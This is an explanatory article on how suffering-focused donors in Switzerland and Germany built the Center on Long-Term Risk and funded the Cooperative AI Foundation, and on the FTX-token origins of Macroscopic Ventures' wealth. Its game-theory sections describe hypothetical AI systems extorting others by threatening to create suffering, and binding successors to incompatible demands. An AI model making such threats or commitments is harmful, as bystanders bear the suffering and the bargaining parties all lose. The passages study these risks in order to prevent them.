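# How suffering-focused donors came to fund cooperative AI research

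## Why would donors who want to prevent suffering pay for research on AI cooperation?

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate better with each other and with people. One of its funders is the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a UK charity that began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss foundation. Some of Macroscopic's founders belonged to a small circle of Swiss and German donors whose main moral concern is preventing suffering. These donors had already built the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity that studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale.

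The argument for preventing suffering by funding game theory and machine learning research relies on a moral view, a forecast about the far future, and a claim about how AI systems are likely to bargain. People who accept one of these often reject another. Donors who want to prevent suffering might more naturally fund medicine or campaigns against factory farming.

### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

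Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. Lukas Gloor explains in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) that most people who hold such a view think other things matter too. Gloor argues largely from thought experiments. In one, a traveller can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to a planet where a thousand beings live in misery and give them the means to live happily. Many people would help the thousand first. In another, you can either die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a machine. Gloor grants that some people would choose the torture and the bliss, but doubts that this entitles them to make the same choice for others.

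Suffering-focused views range from mild ones, on which it takes a great deal of happiness to make up for a given amount of suffering, to the strictest, on which no amount is enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is nearer the mild end. It holds that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and it explicitly commits to respecting and cooperating with people who hold other values.

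An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Gloor measure significance against the total suffering expected in the future, so the threshold depends on one's forecast. They worry that if humans or AI systems settle space, the number of beings able to suffer could grow far larger than it has ever been on Earth. Some of those beings might be digital minds, although philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could suffer.

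This differs from the more familiar concern about extinction. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor give a case that this definition misses: a future with 10^35 happy beings, to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, and civilisation has hardly fallen short of its potential. Yet the unhappy beings alone would outnumber today's human population more than a million billion times. (Usage varies here. Contributors to the Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* count s-risks as one kind of existential risk.)

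This distinction changes what a donor should fund. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over all the futures that might follow, most of them mixed and a few terrible. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness one expects for each unit of suffering and how much one thinks is needed to make up for it. Someone who expects a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering but thinks it takes a thousand to make up for it will want to prevent the terrible futures instead of buying more tickets. Althaus and Gloor advise donors in this position to cooperate with people working to prevent extinction and never to obstruct them.

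### From AI conflict to suffering

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni bases the case for this work on three premises: that people today can predictably improve the long-term future and should try to, that reducing intense suffering is among the top priorities in doing so, and that the best way to reduce it is to avert the worst plausible outcomes. The third premise looks the most open to objection. DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct evidence for such catastrophes, that few agents would have reason to want them, and that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. DiGiovanni answers that hardly anyone works on them and that avoiding a disaster may be easier than building a utopia. These are reasons to investigate s-risks, but they don't show how likely the disasters are.

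For someone who accepts the premises, the argument for studying AI conflict begins with the possibility that several powerful parties will have advanced AI. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda published by CLR, considers this scenario. The parties might be states or companies using AI tools, or AI systems acting with some independence. They could clash even if no system malfunctions, because two systems may each serve their owners faithfully and still fight, much as two loyal armies do. If one actor came to dominate everyone else, the danger of conflict would probably fall, so the argument matters most if power stays spread out.

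Fighting wastes resources, which gives capable systems a reason to settle their disputes. Clifton gives the example of two countries contesting a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they agree on *p*, they can draw lots at the same odds instead, and each avoids losing *c*. Political scientists who study why wars happen point to two main obstacles to such settlements. The parties may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, and each may have private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. DiGiovanni expects both obstacles to apply to very capable AI systems, insofar as those systems behave like rational players of a game.

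Conflict can lead to suffering through threats. Althaus and Gloor point out that if one side in a dispute is compassionate and the other is not, the ruthless side can extort concessions by threatening to bring about terrible states of affairs. The ruthless side need not enjoy cruelty, since the suffering is useful to it only because the other side cares. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) treats such threats as an important form of "agential" s-risk, meaning one that some agent causes on purpose.

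These donors could have funded AI alignment instead, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. DiGiovanni was wary of relying on it. Better alignment could give a malevolent ruler AI systems that obey more reliably. An attempt that almost succeeds might also produce a system that attends closely to suffering but mistakenly aims to increase it. DiGiovanni thought work on cooperation was the more robust choice, and fewer people were doing it.

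### A threat that both sides lose by carrying out

Clifton's agenda illustrates the problem with a small game. A Threatener decides whether to threaten a Target, and the Target decides whether to give in. The first number in each cell is the Target's payoff and the second is the Threatener's.

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
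| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

A successful threat moves 5 units from the Target to the Threatener. If the Target refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat, the Target loses 10 units and the Threatener loses 2. This is the only outcome in the table that reduces the two sides' combined total. If the Target is compassionate and the threat is to create suffering, much of the loss of 10 falls on beings who had no part in the dispute.

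Two of the outcomes are stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. In one, the Threatener threatens and the Target gives in; in the other, the Target would refuse and the Threatener makes no threat. If each player acts on the stable outcome it prefers, the Threatener threatens and the Target refuses, which is the worst cell. On these payoffs, a threat is worth making whenever the chance that the Target gives in exceeds two in seven. At even odds, the Threatener gains 1.5 units on average, and half of its threats end in the worst cell.

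Once the Target has refused, carrying out the threat only leaves the Threatener worse off, so a calculating Threatener should drop it, and a Target who foresees this should always refuse. Clifton gives several reasons why threats might still be believable. A Threatener who faces many opponents may want a reputation for following through. People regularly punish unfair offers even when doing so hurts them too, and AI systems might learn to do the same in training. The Threatener may also bind itself in advance so that it can't back down.

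AI could change the game most by making it easier for each side to bind itself, because software might be able to rewrite itself, or build a successor, in ways that others can check. Each side then has a reason to bind itself first. A Target known to be unable to give in deters the threat and keeps its 5 units, while a Threatener known to be unable to relent collects them. If both bind themselves before seeing what the other did, the payoffs are −10 and −2. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda describes a version in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each learns of the other's demand too late. Adding an escape clause may not help, since an opponent who knows about the clause can make a high demand and wait for the other side to use it.

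One proposal in Clifton's agenda for making threats less harmful is the surrogate goal. The Target adopts an extra goal that has no real value, and responds to threats against it as it would to threats against the things it cares about. If the extra goal is also slightly easier to threaten, the Threatener will threaten it instead. The Target still gives in as often as before, but when it refuses and the Threatener follows through, nothing of real value is lost. A donor worried about threats would want people to do this kind of work, which combines game theory and AI design.

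### Who else wants the research

None of this requires a suffering-focused outlook. A carried-out threat is bad for both players in the table whatever they value, and so is a war over a dispute they could have settled by drawing lots. In 2020 Allan Dafoe, then best known for work on AI governance, and several colleagues made a broader case in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). The paper inspired CAIF's work. It defines a problem of cooperation as any situation in which agents could make themselves jointly better off but cannot easily do so. Its examples include driving on motorways, scheduling meetings, commerce, peace and preparing for pandemics.

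The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) took up this wider framing. It funds and encourages work to raise the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit, without giving suffering special priority. CAIF defines cooperative intelligence as the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, though it says researchers still need to make the concept more precise. By advanced AI it means today's best systems and those of the next ten to twenty years, together with the people and organisations around them. This scope is much broader than extortion between superhuman machines, and would include a study of how an AI system might help two neighbours share a water supply.

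In its fundraising appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) offered one set of reasons to donors who wanted to reduce s-risks and another to donors who simply worried about a world with many competing AI systems. The appeal included an endorsement from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left CLR for OpenAI and who called AI cooperation and s-risk reduction "high priority almost regardless of your values". As a former employee writing in a fundraising appeal, Kokotajlo was likely to be sympathetic, and "high priority" is a stronger claim than the argument supports. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly as bad as an s-risk, and much more likely, may be glad that cooperation research exists but still give first to work on the danger that a single AI system, indifferent to people, takes control.

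### The dual-use objection

The skills that help a system cooperate can also help it deceive and coerce. An agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to find a deal that suits them or a lie they will believe, and the ability to commit to an agreement also lets it commit to carrying out a threat. This objection is especially serious for suffering-focused donors, because research that made threats more credible could cause the outcome they are paying to prevent. Clifton raised it in the 2020 agenda, noting that better theory about commitment might make threats more common and more effective, and that some critics think idealised models of rationality did harm when Cold War strategists applied them.

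CAIF accepts the problem and says it favours "differential progress", meaning research that advances skills that raise welfare across a wide range of settings more than it advances skills equally useful for manipulating or disempowering others. Clifton and Sammy Martin, both then at CLR, gave a seminar on how to define and measure such progress in a series CAIF ran in early 2022.

This is a sensible rule for choosing projects, but it is hard to apply because the good and bad uses often depend on the same ability. AIs that lock in incompatible demands and AIs that promise to cooperate if and only if the other does the same are both making credible commitments, which differ in their content and timing. A funder therefore has to judge each project by the kind of commitment it would make easier, and reasonable people will judge differently. CLR still uses the idea in its 2026 agenda, and it plans,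 by default, to withhold one of its own tests of AI reasoning from AI companies in case they use it to train more capable systems.

### The organisations

- The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity that housed CLR until the end of 2021 and ceased operations in 2025.
- CLR does research on s-risks. It began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, an entry on a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers.
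- The CLR Fund is a pooled fund that makes grants to outside researchers and students. CLR appoints its managers.
- Macroscopic Ventures is the Swiss foundation behind CAIF. It started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) and went by Polaris Ventures from July 2022, before adopting its current name.
- CAIF is the UK charity that funds research on cooperative AI.
- The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) is a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Its leader, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, also advises CAIF.
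- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large US grantmaker whose money comes mainly from the foundation Good Ventures.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, most of which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays.

Macroscopic paid both CAIF and CLR, while Open Philanthropy and SFF's donors also supported CLR.

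## Who were the Swiss and German donors, and what did they build before 2019?

The donors began as students in a group that formed in Switzerland in 2011, to which the Center on Long-Term Risk traces its history. They belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. For several years, the group's members put far more money into animals, global poverty and recruiting others than into AI. Volunteers began the group's research on the far future in 2013, and by the end of 2019 it had replaced most of their other projects.

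### From a student group to a foundation

Holly Morgan, who had helped start the movement in Oxford, met the Swiss group at a ski resort in 2013 and described the visit in *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*, published by The Life You Can Save. About 30 people came, mostly from Switzerland. In Morgan's view, the group's biggest success so far was a brief ban on meat in their university cafeteria, which led to 150 newspaper articles and a talk show appearance. Morgan noticed that effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden cared more about animal activism than those in English-speaking countries did. One talk at the camp was about the suffering of wild animals.

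The group was small but had founded many organisations, two of which handled most of the money. GBS Switzerland, an association in Basel, was the local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation. Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), also in Basel, was founded in the summer of 2013 and connected the various groups. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, EACH obtained tax-deductible status slightly earlier than GBS Switzerland, so some major early donors gave to EACH and some employees were formally employed by it. Both associations funded the same projects.

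The group consolidated its organisations in 2015. It set up the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) under a charter dated 24 July, GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to EAF in November, and EACH dissolved in December. EAF's charter committed it to improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, and listed poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies among its concerns. EAF also had a German arm, a charitable association in Berlin.

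Between 2012 and 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its predecessors built up the effective altruism movement in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, where there were eventually more than 30 local groups. They ran conferences in Basel and Berlin and launched Sentience Politics, a think tank that put animal welfare measures to the vote in Swiss cities. Another of their ballot initiatives led Zurich to raise its annual development budget from about $3 million to about $8 million.

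The philosopher Adriano Mannino co-founded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and was its president. When he resigned, EAF called him the main creative mind behind many of its activities and cited strategic differences with the management as one reason he left. By June 2017 Lukas Gloor was president and Jonas Vollmer, another co-founder, was vice-president. The unpaid board also included David Althaus and Ruairi Donnelly, who had joined in 2016, and Tobias Baumann, who joined in 2017. Gloor, Althaus and Baumann oversaw EAF's money as board members and also did some of its research, writing about s-risks.

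Brian Tomasik, an American software engineer who worked on Microsoft's search engine, contributed a great deal to the research project. He had published essays on ethics since 2006. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* records that on 11 July 2013 he opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would study future suffering. The organisation became the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), now called CLR. Tomasik left Microsoft that October to concentrate on research.

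Tomasik reports raising FRI's entire budget for 2015 and hiring its first full-time employee, but he does not say who gave the money or where they lived. "Swiss and German donors" is therefore a loose description of the people who paid for the early research, though the organisations were Swiss and German.

### Pledges, salaries and poker winnings

Most of the early income came from individuals, whose donations made up 93% of it in 2013. Membership fees made up the other 7%. Many supporters had pledged a share of their own income. Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism*, a page introducing the idea to German readers, mentions people who gave 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and others who gave away everything they earned above a certain threshold.

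Some went further and chose their jobs for the salary so they could donate more, a practice known as earning to give. Tomasik was among the first in the movement to argue for it, and has donated about $200,000 to various charities since 2009. For *Wieviel Gutes ist gut genug*, Leuenberger (2018) interviewed a 31-year-old software developer in Zurich who had worked for a press freedom organisation in Sweden. After reading the philosopher Peter Singer, he took a well-paid job in Switzerland to earn money to give away, and was donating 55% to 60% of his salary. Some of it went to EAF to spread its ideas. He mainly wanted to help people and animals and make effective altruism better known. Supporters like him were paying for a movement, so a donation to EAF doesn't show that the donor was worried about s-risks.

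GBS Switzerland and EACH passed on much of the money they received. In 2014, they allocated CHF 795,369, 62% of it as grants. Donors could name the charities they wanted to support, and the board followed every such request. In 2015, grants made up 65% of total spending, which reached CHF 1,119,338. Donors gave this way partly for tax reasons, since many of the charities they favoured were foreign and direct gifts to them would not have been deductible at home. EAF continued this service for donors in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands until late 2021, and raised more than €19 million for other charities through it.

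Its best-known fundraising project was Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which recruited professional poker players, a shrewd choice because they already made their living by comparing expected values. In a radio story carried by WFAE (2014), the poker champion Liv Boeree recalled that she and some fellow players had begun to wonder what they were contributing to the world. Mutual friends put her in touch with Mannino, and she went to Switzerland for dinner. "They completely sold me," she said. They launched REG with a few others in 2014, and around 50 professionals, many of them German, soon joined. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, REG asked players to pledge at least 2% of their gross winnings, which REG estimated was usually 5% to 10% of their net income.

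REG and the tax service raised $9,968,506 for other charities in 2018, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's review of that year. More than half came from a December matching campaign among poker players. Of the total, 40% went to global health and development, 32% to work on the long-term future and 23% to animal welfare. The two projects cost about $171,000 to run.

EAF also estimated what donors would have given without its help, and concluded that charities would not otherwise have received $5.5 million of the 2018 total. For the tax service, it assumed that a donor who gave *A* and paid tax at a marginal rate *t* would have given *A*√(1 − *t*) without the deduction. At the 33% rate it used for Germany, someone who gave €100 would otherwise have given about €82, so EAF claimed credit for €18.

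The estimate for REG rests on the weaker assumption that the poker players would never have heard of effective giving from anyone else. EAF admitted that some probably would have. It did discount the December campaign, crediting itself with only 60% of the donations.

### What the research cost and who paid

Very little of this money reached the s-risk researchers at first. The table shows spending on FRI (later CLR) for selected years. A Swiss franc was worth roughly a dollar throughout.

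| Year | Spending on research project |
|---|---|
| 2013 | None (volunteers only) |
| 2014 | $28,422 |
| 2015 | CHF 72,261 |
| 2016 | CHF 245,154 |
| 2019 | CHF 1,296,469 |

The first two figures come from the *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and the others from the accounts of EAF and its projects. In 2014, research made up less than 4% of what GBS Switzerland and EACH allocated, compared with 14% for Sentience Politics. The 2019 figure includes about CHF 277,000 that CLR passed on in grants and scholarships, but even without that money, spending had quadrupled in three years.

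The turning point came in 2016, the year for which EAF explained most fully how it divided its income. Donors gave CHF 372,375 for particular projects, but only 14% of that was for FRI. Sentience Politics and REG each received more than twice as much as FRI. Donors gave another CHF 877,918 without conditions, and the board assigned half of it to FRI. The board said it had considered donors' interests and preferences as well as its own judgement of each project's effectiveness and need for money, so some of these donors may have wanted their money to go to FRI. Still, the growth of s-risk research in 2016 depended mainly on a decision by the board, several of whose members worked on the subject.

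FRI could not spend the money that quickly. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* shows that the project took in CHF 565,148 and ended the year with a surplus of CHF 315,703. All of EAF's donors at that point were private. EAF's *ANBI Information*, a notice for Dutch tax purposes, likewise states that most of the foundation's funding came from individuals who had pledged part of their income, and that no institution gave it a significant amount.

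In late 2018, however, *Our plans for 2019* told supporters that EAF relied on "a very small number of donors for 80% of our funding". Vollmer wrote it with Stefan Torges, who had just joined as co-executive director. Such concentration is possible even with many donors, since a wealthy person who pledges a tenth of their income can easily give more than hundreds of students who do the same. Torges and Vollmer did not name the large donors or say how many there were. If the share held for the 2019 budget of $925,000, these donors were providing about $740,000 a year.

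EAF had trouble finding more donors. In 2018 it spent about 100 hours fundraising among people in the blockchain business and another 100 among wealthy Germans, but neither effort brought in a major donation. It concluded that s-risks from AI were "particularly ill-suited" to fundraising outside effective altruism.

The Effective Altruism Foundation had reserves of $1.4 million, enough for 18 months, so the small base was not an immediate danger. Its *Investment Policy* (2019) called for nine to twelve months of expenses in cash and the rest in funds that track the world stock market. The board reasoned that altruists can usually tolerate more risk than ordinary investors. The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless had to draw on its savings in 2019. Its *Profit and Loss* statement for that year lists income of CHF 1,094,805 and a loss of CHF 225,899.

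### Choosing research over everything else

CLR moved away from projects other than s-risk research gradually, and some of them continued. In its own history, CLR writes that it pursued many such projects before 2019 and that "in 2019, this stops". But Sentience Politics had already become independent in 2017, and EAF began handing its community work to other effective altruism organisations in 2018. REG and the tax service carried on, though EAF no longer tried to expand them, and the Zurich ballot initiative ran until voters approved a counterproposal in November 2019.

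EAF said it made the change because it believed that few others were studying worst-case risks from AI and that its own staff were particularly well placed to do so. It also said that money had become less scarce in effective altruism, which made fundraising for other charities less valuable. Torges and Vollmer added that the old approach to fundraising was a poor way to fund what they now thought most useful, such as individual scholars and little-known research groups. They thought EAF had been too slow to act on this.

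According to *Our plans for 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk had repeatedly asked others in the movement for feedback. In response, it chose to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway.

Torges and Vollmer also announced that supporters could no longer reserve a gift for one project, such as REG or FRI, although EAF might make exceptions for large donations. In 2016, donors who chose a project had mostly chosen something other than FRI. Now a small donor who liked EAF's outreach would be funding mostly s-risk research, and could object only by giving elsewhere.

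In 2019 EAF gave up a free office in Berlin and moved its headquarters to London, where it hoped to keep staff more easily and work with researchers there and in Oxford. The budget for 2020 rose to $994,000, even though EAF expected to employ only 7.4 full-time-equivalent staff, down from the 12 planned for 2019. A two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy made EAF less dependent on private donors, but it still asked its supporters for at least $185,000 by the end of 2019. Its leaders later acknowledged that they had not foreseen how much the new strategy would change everyone's daily work. Some supporters disliked the move to London and thought EAF had made the decision carelessly.

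### A new name, a UK charity and the end of EAF

FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. In *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. The word "institute" is also legally protected in the UK. EAF put "suffering" in the tagline and mission statement but kept it out of the new name, because academics and others outside the movement tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. The legal entities kept the name EAF.

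The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) separated from EAF at the end of 2021, when its operations moved to an independent charity registered in England and Wales. According to an older version of CLR's *Transparency* page, the new charity exists to advance education, mainly about emerging technologies such as AI, and to pursue any other charitable purpose its trustees choose. Suffering is not among these stated purposes, which would allow CLR to drop s-risks altogether, so its trustees and the donors they depend on determine whether it keeps to its original cause.

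EAF had little left to do after that. Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that raises money for effective charities, took over the service for tax-deductible donations in Germany and Switzerland. EAF's largest programme in 2022 was supporting CLR, partly by collecting donations for it. The Swiss foundation entered liquidation on 16 December 2024, and EAF stopped operating in 2025. Its website now refers supporters to CLR, which it describes as continuing a similar mission.

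## Where did the foundation behind the grant get its money?

In 2019, while EAF was dropping most of its other projects to focus on s-risk research, several people from its circle set up a second organisation in Basel, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Two years later it reportedly had about $550 million, hundreds of times what EAF had held in reserve. Most of this wealth grew from a single gift of cryptocurrency from Ruairi Donnelly, an EAF board member who went to work for Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

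### One association, three names

Macroscopic began as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), which was entered in the Basel commercial register on 18 September 2019. People usually call it a foundation, but its legal form is an association (*Verein*), according to Moneyhouse, a service that republishes Swiss register data. Unlike a Swiss foundation, which a public authority supervises, an association answers mainly to its own members.

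By June 2023 Donnelly was the board's president, David Althaus was its vice-president, and Jonas Vollmer belonged to both the board and the management. All three had served on EAF's board. The fourth member, Daniel Kestenholz, had worked part-time at CLR as an operations analyst until 2020.

Macroscopic's statutes commit it to improving the quality of life of future generations, mainly by supporting research on technological risks and how to avoid them. They list AI, game theory, population ethics and the study of peace and conflict among the relevant fields. Like the purposes of CLR's English charity, the 2023 version did not mention suffering. By June 2026, the association had added that it may also work to protect animals and reduce their suffering, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, an extract from the same register.

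Macroscopic did not announce its work for more than a year after its founding. In December 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk told its supporters that some of its staff were advising "a newly founded nonprofit" that would soon announce what it was doing.

CERR became Polaris Ventures on 1 July 2022 and was using the name Macroscopic Ventures by 2025, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures*. The company number stayed the same, so all three names refer to one organisation. The first change came four months before FTX went bankrupt, so it can't have been an attempt to escape the scandal. The second came after the bankruptcy, and no reason for it appears in the register.

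### How a salary became 11 million tokens

Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. His lawyer says he already intended to give part of his income to charity when he started there in 2017, much like the EAF supporters who were earning to give. When FTX launched in 2019, Donnelly became its chief of staff. FTX issued a digital token, FTT, for use on the exchange, and let early employees buy it for 5 cents. It began trading publicly a few weeks later at $1.

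In February 2023, WSJ Pro Bankruptcy, a news service of the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Donnelly had used this offer by asking FTX to convert $562,000 of his salary into FTT and send the tokens to Macroscopic. The version closest to the original article is *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a digest from the American Bankruptcy Institute. Macroscopic's financial statements recorded the tokens as a grant.

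Donnelly gave up $562,000 in salary for FTT tokens at 5 cents each, enough for 11.24 million of them. At the opening price of $1, they were worth $11.24 million, twenty times the forgone salary, and FTT later traded far above $1.

This makes it hard to say how much Donnelly gave. He went without $562,000 in pay, but he could have kept the tokens and sold them himself. By that measure he gave up closer to $11 million, although selling that many tokens of a new currency at once would have driven the price down.

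Macroscopic made millions of dollars by selling some of its tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX. He left in 2020 to spend more time on Macroscopic, according to a summary of the *Journal*'s story by the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that most of Macroscopic's wealth came from Donnelly's original transfer. One of his colleagues at FTX and Alameda also gave FTT, but only $30,000 worth.

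The main criticism, summed up by the phrase "insider token prices" in the digest's title, is that a charity made its fortune by selling tokens to the public for $1 or more after an executive had bought them for 5 cents on terms no outsider could get. Donnelly also worked for the company that had created the token, and could presumably judge its prospects better than the buyers.

Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, replied that the tokens were unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". Halperin's law firm, Mintz, added in *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices* that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. Mintz's title has "employee" where the digest has "insider". The *Journal* had changed its own wording, and at least one other outlet then corrected its headline to match.

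Halperin's reply is about who owned the tokens and the criticism is about their price, so both could be right. If the tokens were wages, Donnelly was free to give them away, but he still got them at a price the public was never offered. Start-ups often give early employees cheap shares because those employees risk the company failing, and in 2019 FTX was an unproven exchange. The speed of the gain is more unusual, because start-up employees typically wait years before they can sell their shares to the public, whereas FTT had a public market within weeks.

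### A fortune on paper

The edit history of the EA Forum's wiki entry on Macroscopic includes several estimates of the organization's assets that editors later removed. The last row of the table comes from CryptoPotato's summary of the *Journal*'s story.

| Date | Reported assets |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million |
| September 2021 | about $550 million, mostly illiquid |
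| July 2022 | about $200 million |
| February 2023 | about $150 million, including about $30 million frozen at FTX |

These are rough figures. One editor, Pablo, entered the first four and credited the $45 million to Stefan Torges's December 2020 post on CLR's plans. The main text of that post discusses CERR but gives no figure for its assets. The $350 million may have come from a transparency page that CERR published in 2021, which was also in the entry's references.

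If the figures are even roughly right, Macroscopic's wealth grew twelvefold in less than a year. Cryptocurrency can produce growth that fast, unlike grants or ordinary investments. If Macroscopic had kept all 11.24 million tokens until September 2021 and owned nothing else, FTT would have had to trade at about $49 for the holding to be worth $550 million. Macroscopic had already sold some of its tokens, so either the price was higher or its other holdings had also done very well.

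"Mostly illiquid" means that Macroscopic could not quickly have turned most of the $550 million into cash for close to that value. It could still afford to make bolder grants. The $15 million it committed to CAIF in early May 2021 was a third of its reported wealth in late 2020, but only about 4% of its reported wealth at the end of May. An organisation with $45 million might well have hesitated to promise a third of it to one new charity.

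Most of the fortune was gone before FTX failed. The reported total fell by $350 million, or 64%, between September 2021 and July 2022, probably because cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply in the first half of 2022. It fell by about another $50 million over the months that included the bankruptcy, though some of that may be money that Macroscopic gave away.

### The frozen account

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and its customers lost access to their accounts. Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures, was one of them. News sites that retold the *Journal*'s story disagreed about how much money it had there:

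- International Business Times' *Ex-FTX Executive Wants To Cash Out Frozen Millions His Foundation Generated* put the frozen sum at around $150 million.
- CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* treated $150 million as the charity's profit from selling FTT, with $30 million of it locked.
- AMBCrypto's *Ex-FTX executive’s charity made millions from insider deal on FTT* reported that the charity was seeking $150 million, but also that it had $150 million in total and could not reach $30 million.
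- CryptoPotato reported total assets of $150 million, of which about $30 million, or 20%, was at FTX.

CryptoPotato's version is the most plausible. If the whole $150 million had been in the frozen account, Macroscopic would have owned nothing else, but it had already invested in AI companies. CryptoSlate seems to have mistaken Macroscopic's total assets for its earnings from FTT, since it also reported that 20% of the charity's wealth was frozen.

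CryptoSlate also reported that Macroscopic had filed a motion asking the court to unlock the money. This is doubtful, because CryptoSlate attributed Halperin's comment about FTX's funds to a court filing of 14 February, while his law firm says he made it to the *Journal*, which ran its story that day. Other outlets reported that Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar. In such sales, which are common in bankruptcies, an investor pays the creditor a fraction of the claim in cash, then collects whatever the bankrupt company eventually pays. At 10 cents on the dollar, a $30 million claim would have brought in $3 million.

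No public account explains what happened to the claim, and the court record may never show it. Buyers report their purchases to the court, but the filings can withhold the seller's name. A September 2026 entry on the FTX docket, reproduced by the case-tracking service ElevenFlo, names Serrur Investment Partners as the buyer but lists the seller only as "Name on file." If Macroscopic sold the claim in early 2023, it took a heavy loss on the $30 million, but if it kept the claim, its return depended on how much the bankrupt company's managers recovered.

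In February 2023 those managers also wrote to politicians and others who had received payments from FTX or its executives, asking for the money back. They warned that giving the money to charity would not protect it, because they could pursue the charity and "any subsequent transferee". If the warning had applied to Donnelly's tokens, the managers might in principle have pursued the proceeds from Macroscopic to CAIF, so Halperin's argument about wages also mattered to those two organizations. The news reports from that month do not mention a demand on Macroscopic.

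A later case gives Halperin's argument some support. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reports that Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX employee whom Bankman-Fried had recruited, wanted $650,000 in bonus pay to go to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. The trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors objected. In January 2026 the bankruptcy court in Delaware ruled against the trust, accepting that an FTX employee could direct his pay to a charity, and the trust appealed. The cases differ because Rheingans-Yoo was claiming money from the bankruptcy, whereas FTX had handed over Donnelly's tokens years before.

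### Shares in Anthropic

Macroscopic put some of its new wealth into AI companies. One was Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, which Dario and Daniela Amodei founded in 2021. According to another EA Forum wiki entry, Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds under the name CERR. Jaan Tallinn led the first, a $124 million Series A, and the other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

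Bankman-Fried led the Series B, the second round, which raised $580 million. Tallinn invested again, alongside Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues. Macroscopic was thus investing with the man whose exchange had issued the token that most of Macroscopic's wealth came from. It had another link to Anthropic because Dario Amodei joined the board of CAIF.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was worth a record $1.5 trillion on its debut. It sold its shares at $83 each. They closed at $88.91 the next day, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and the price has moved a lot since.

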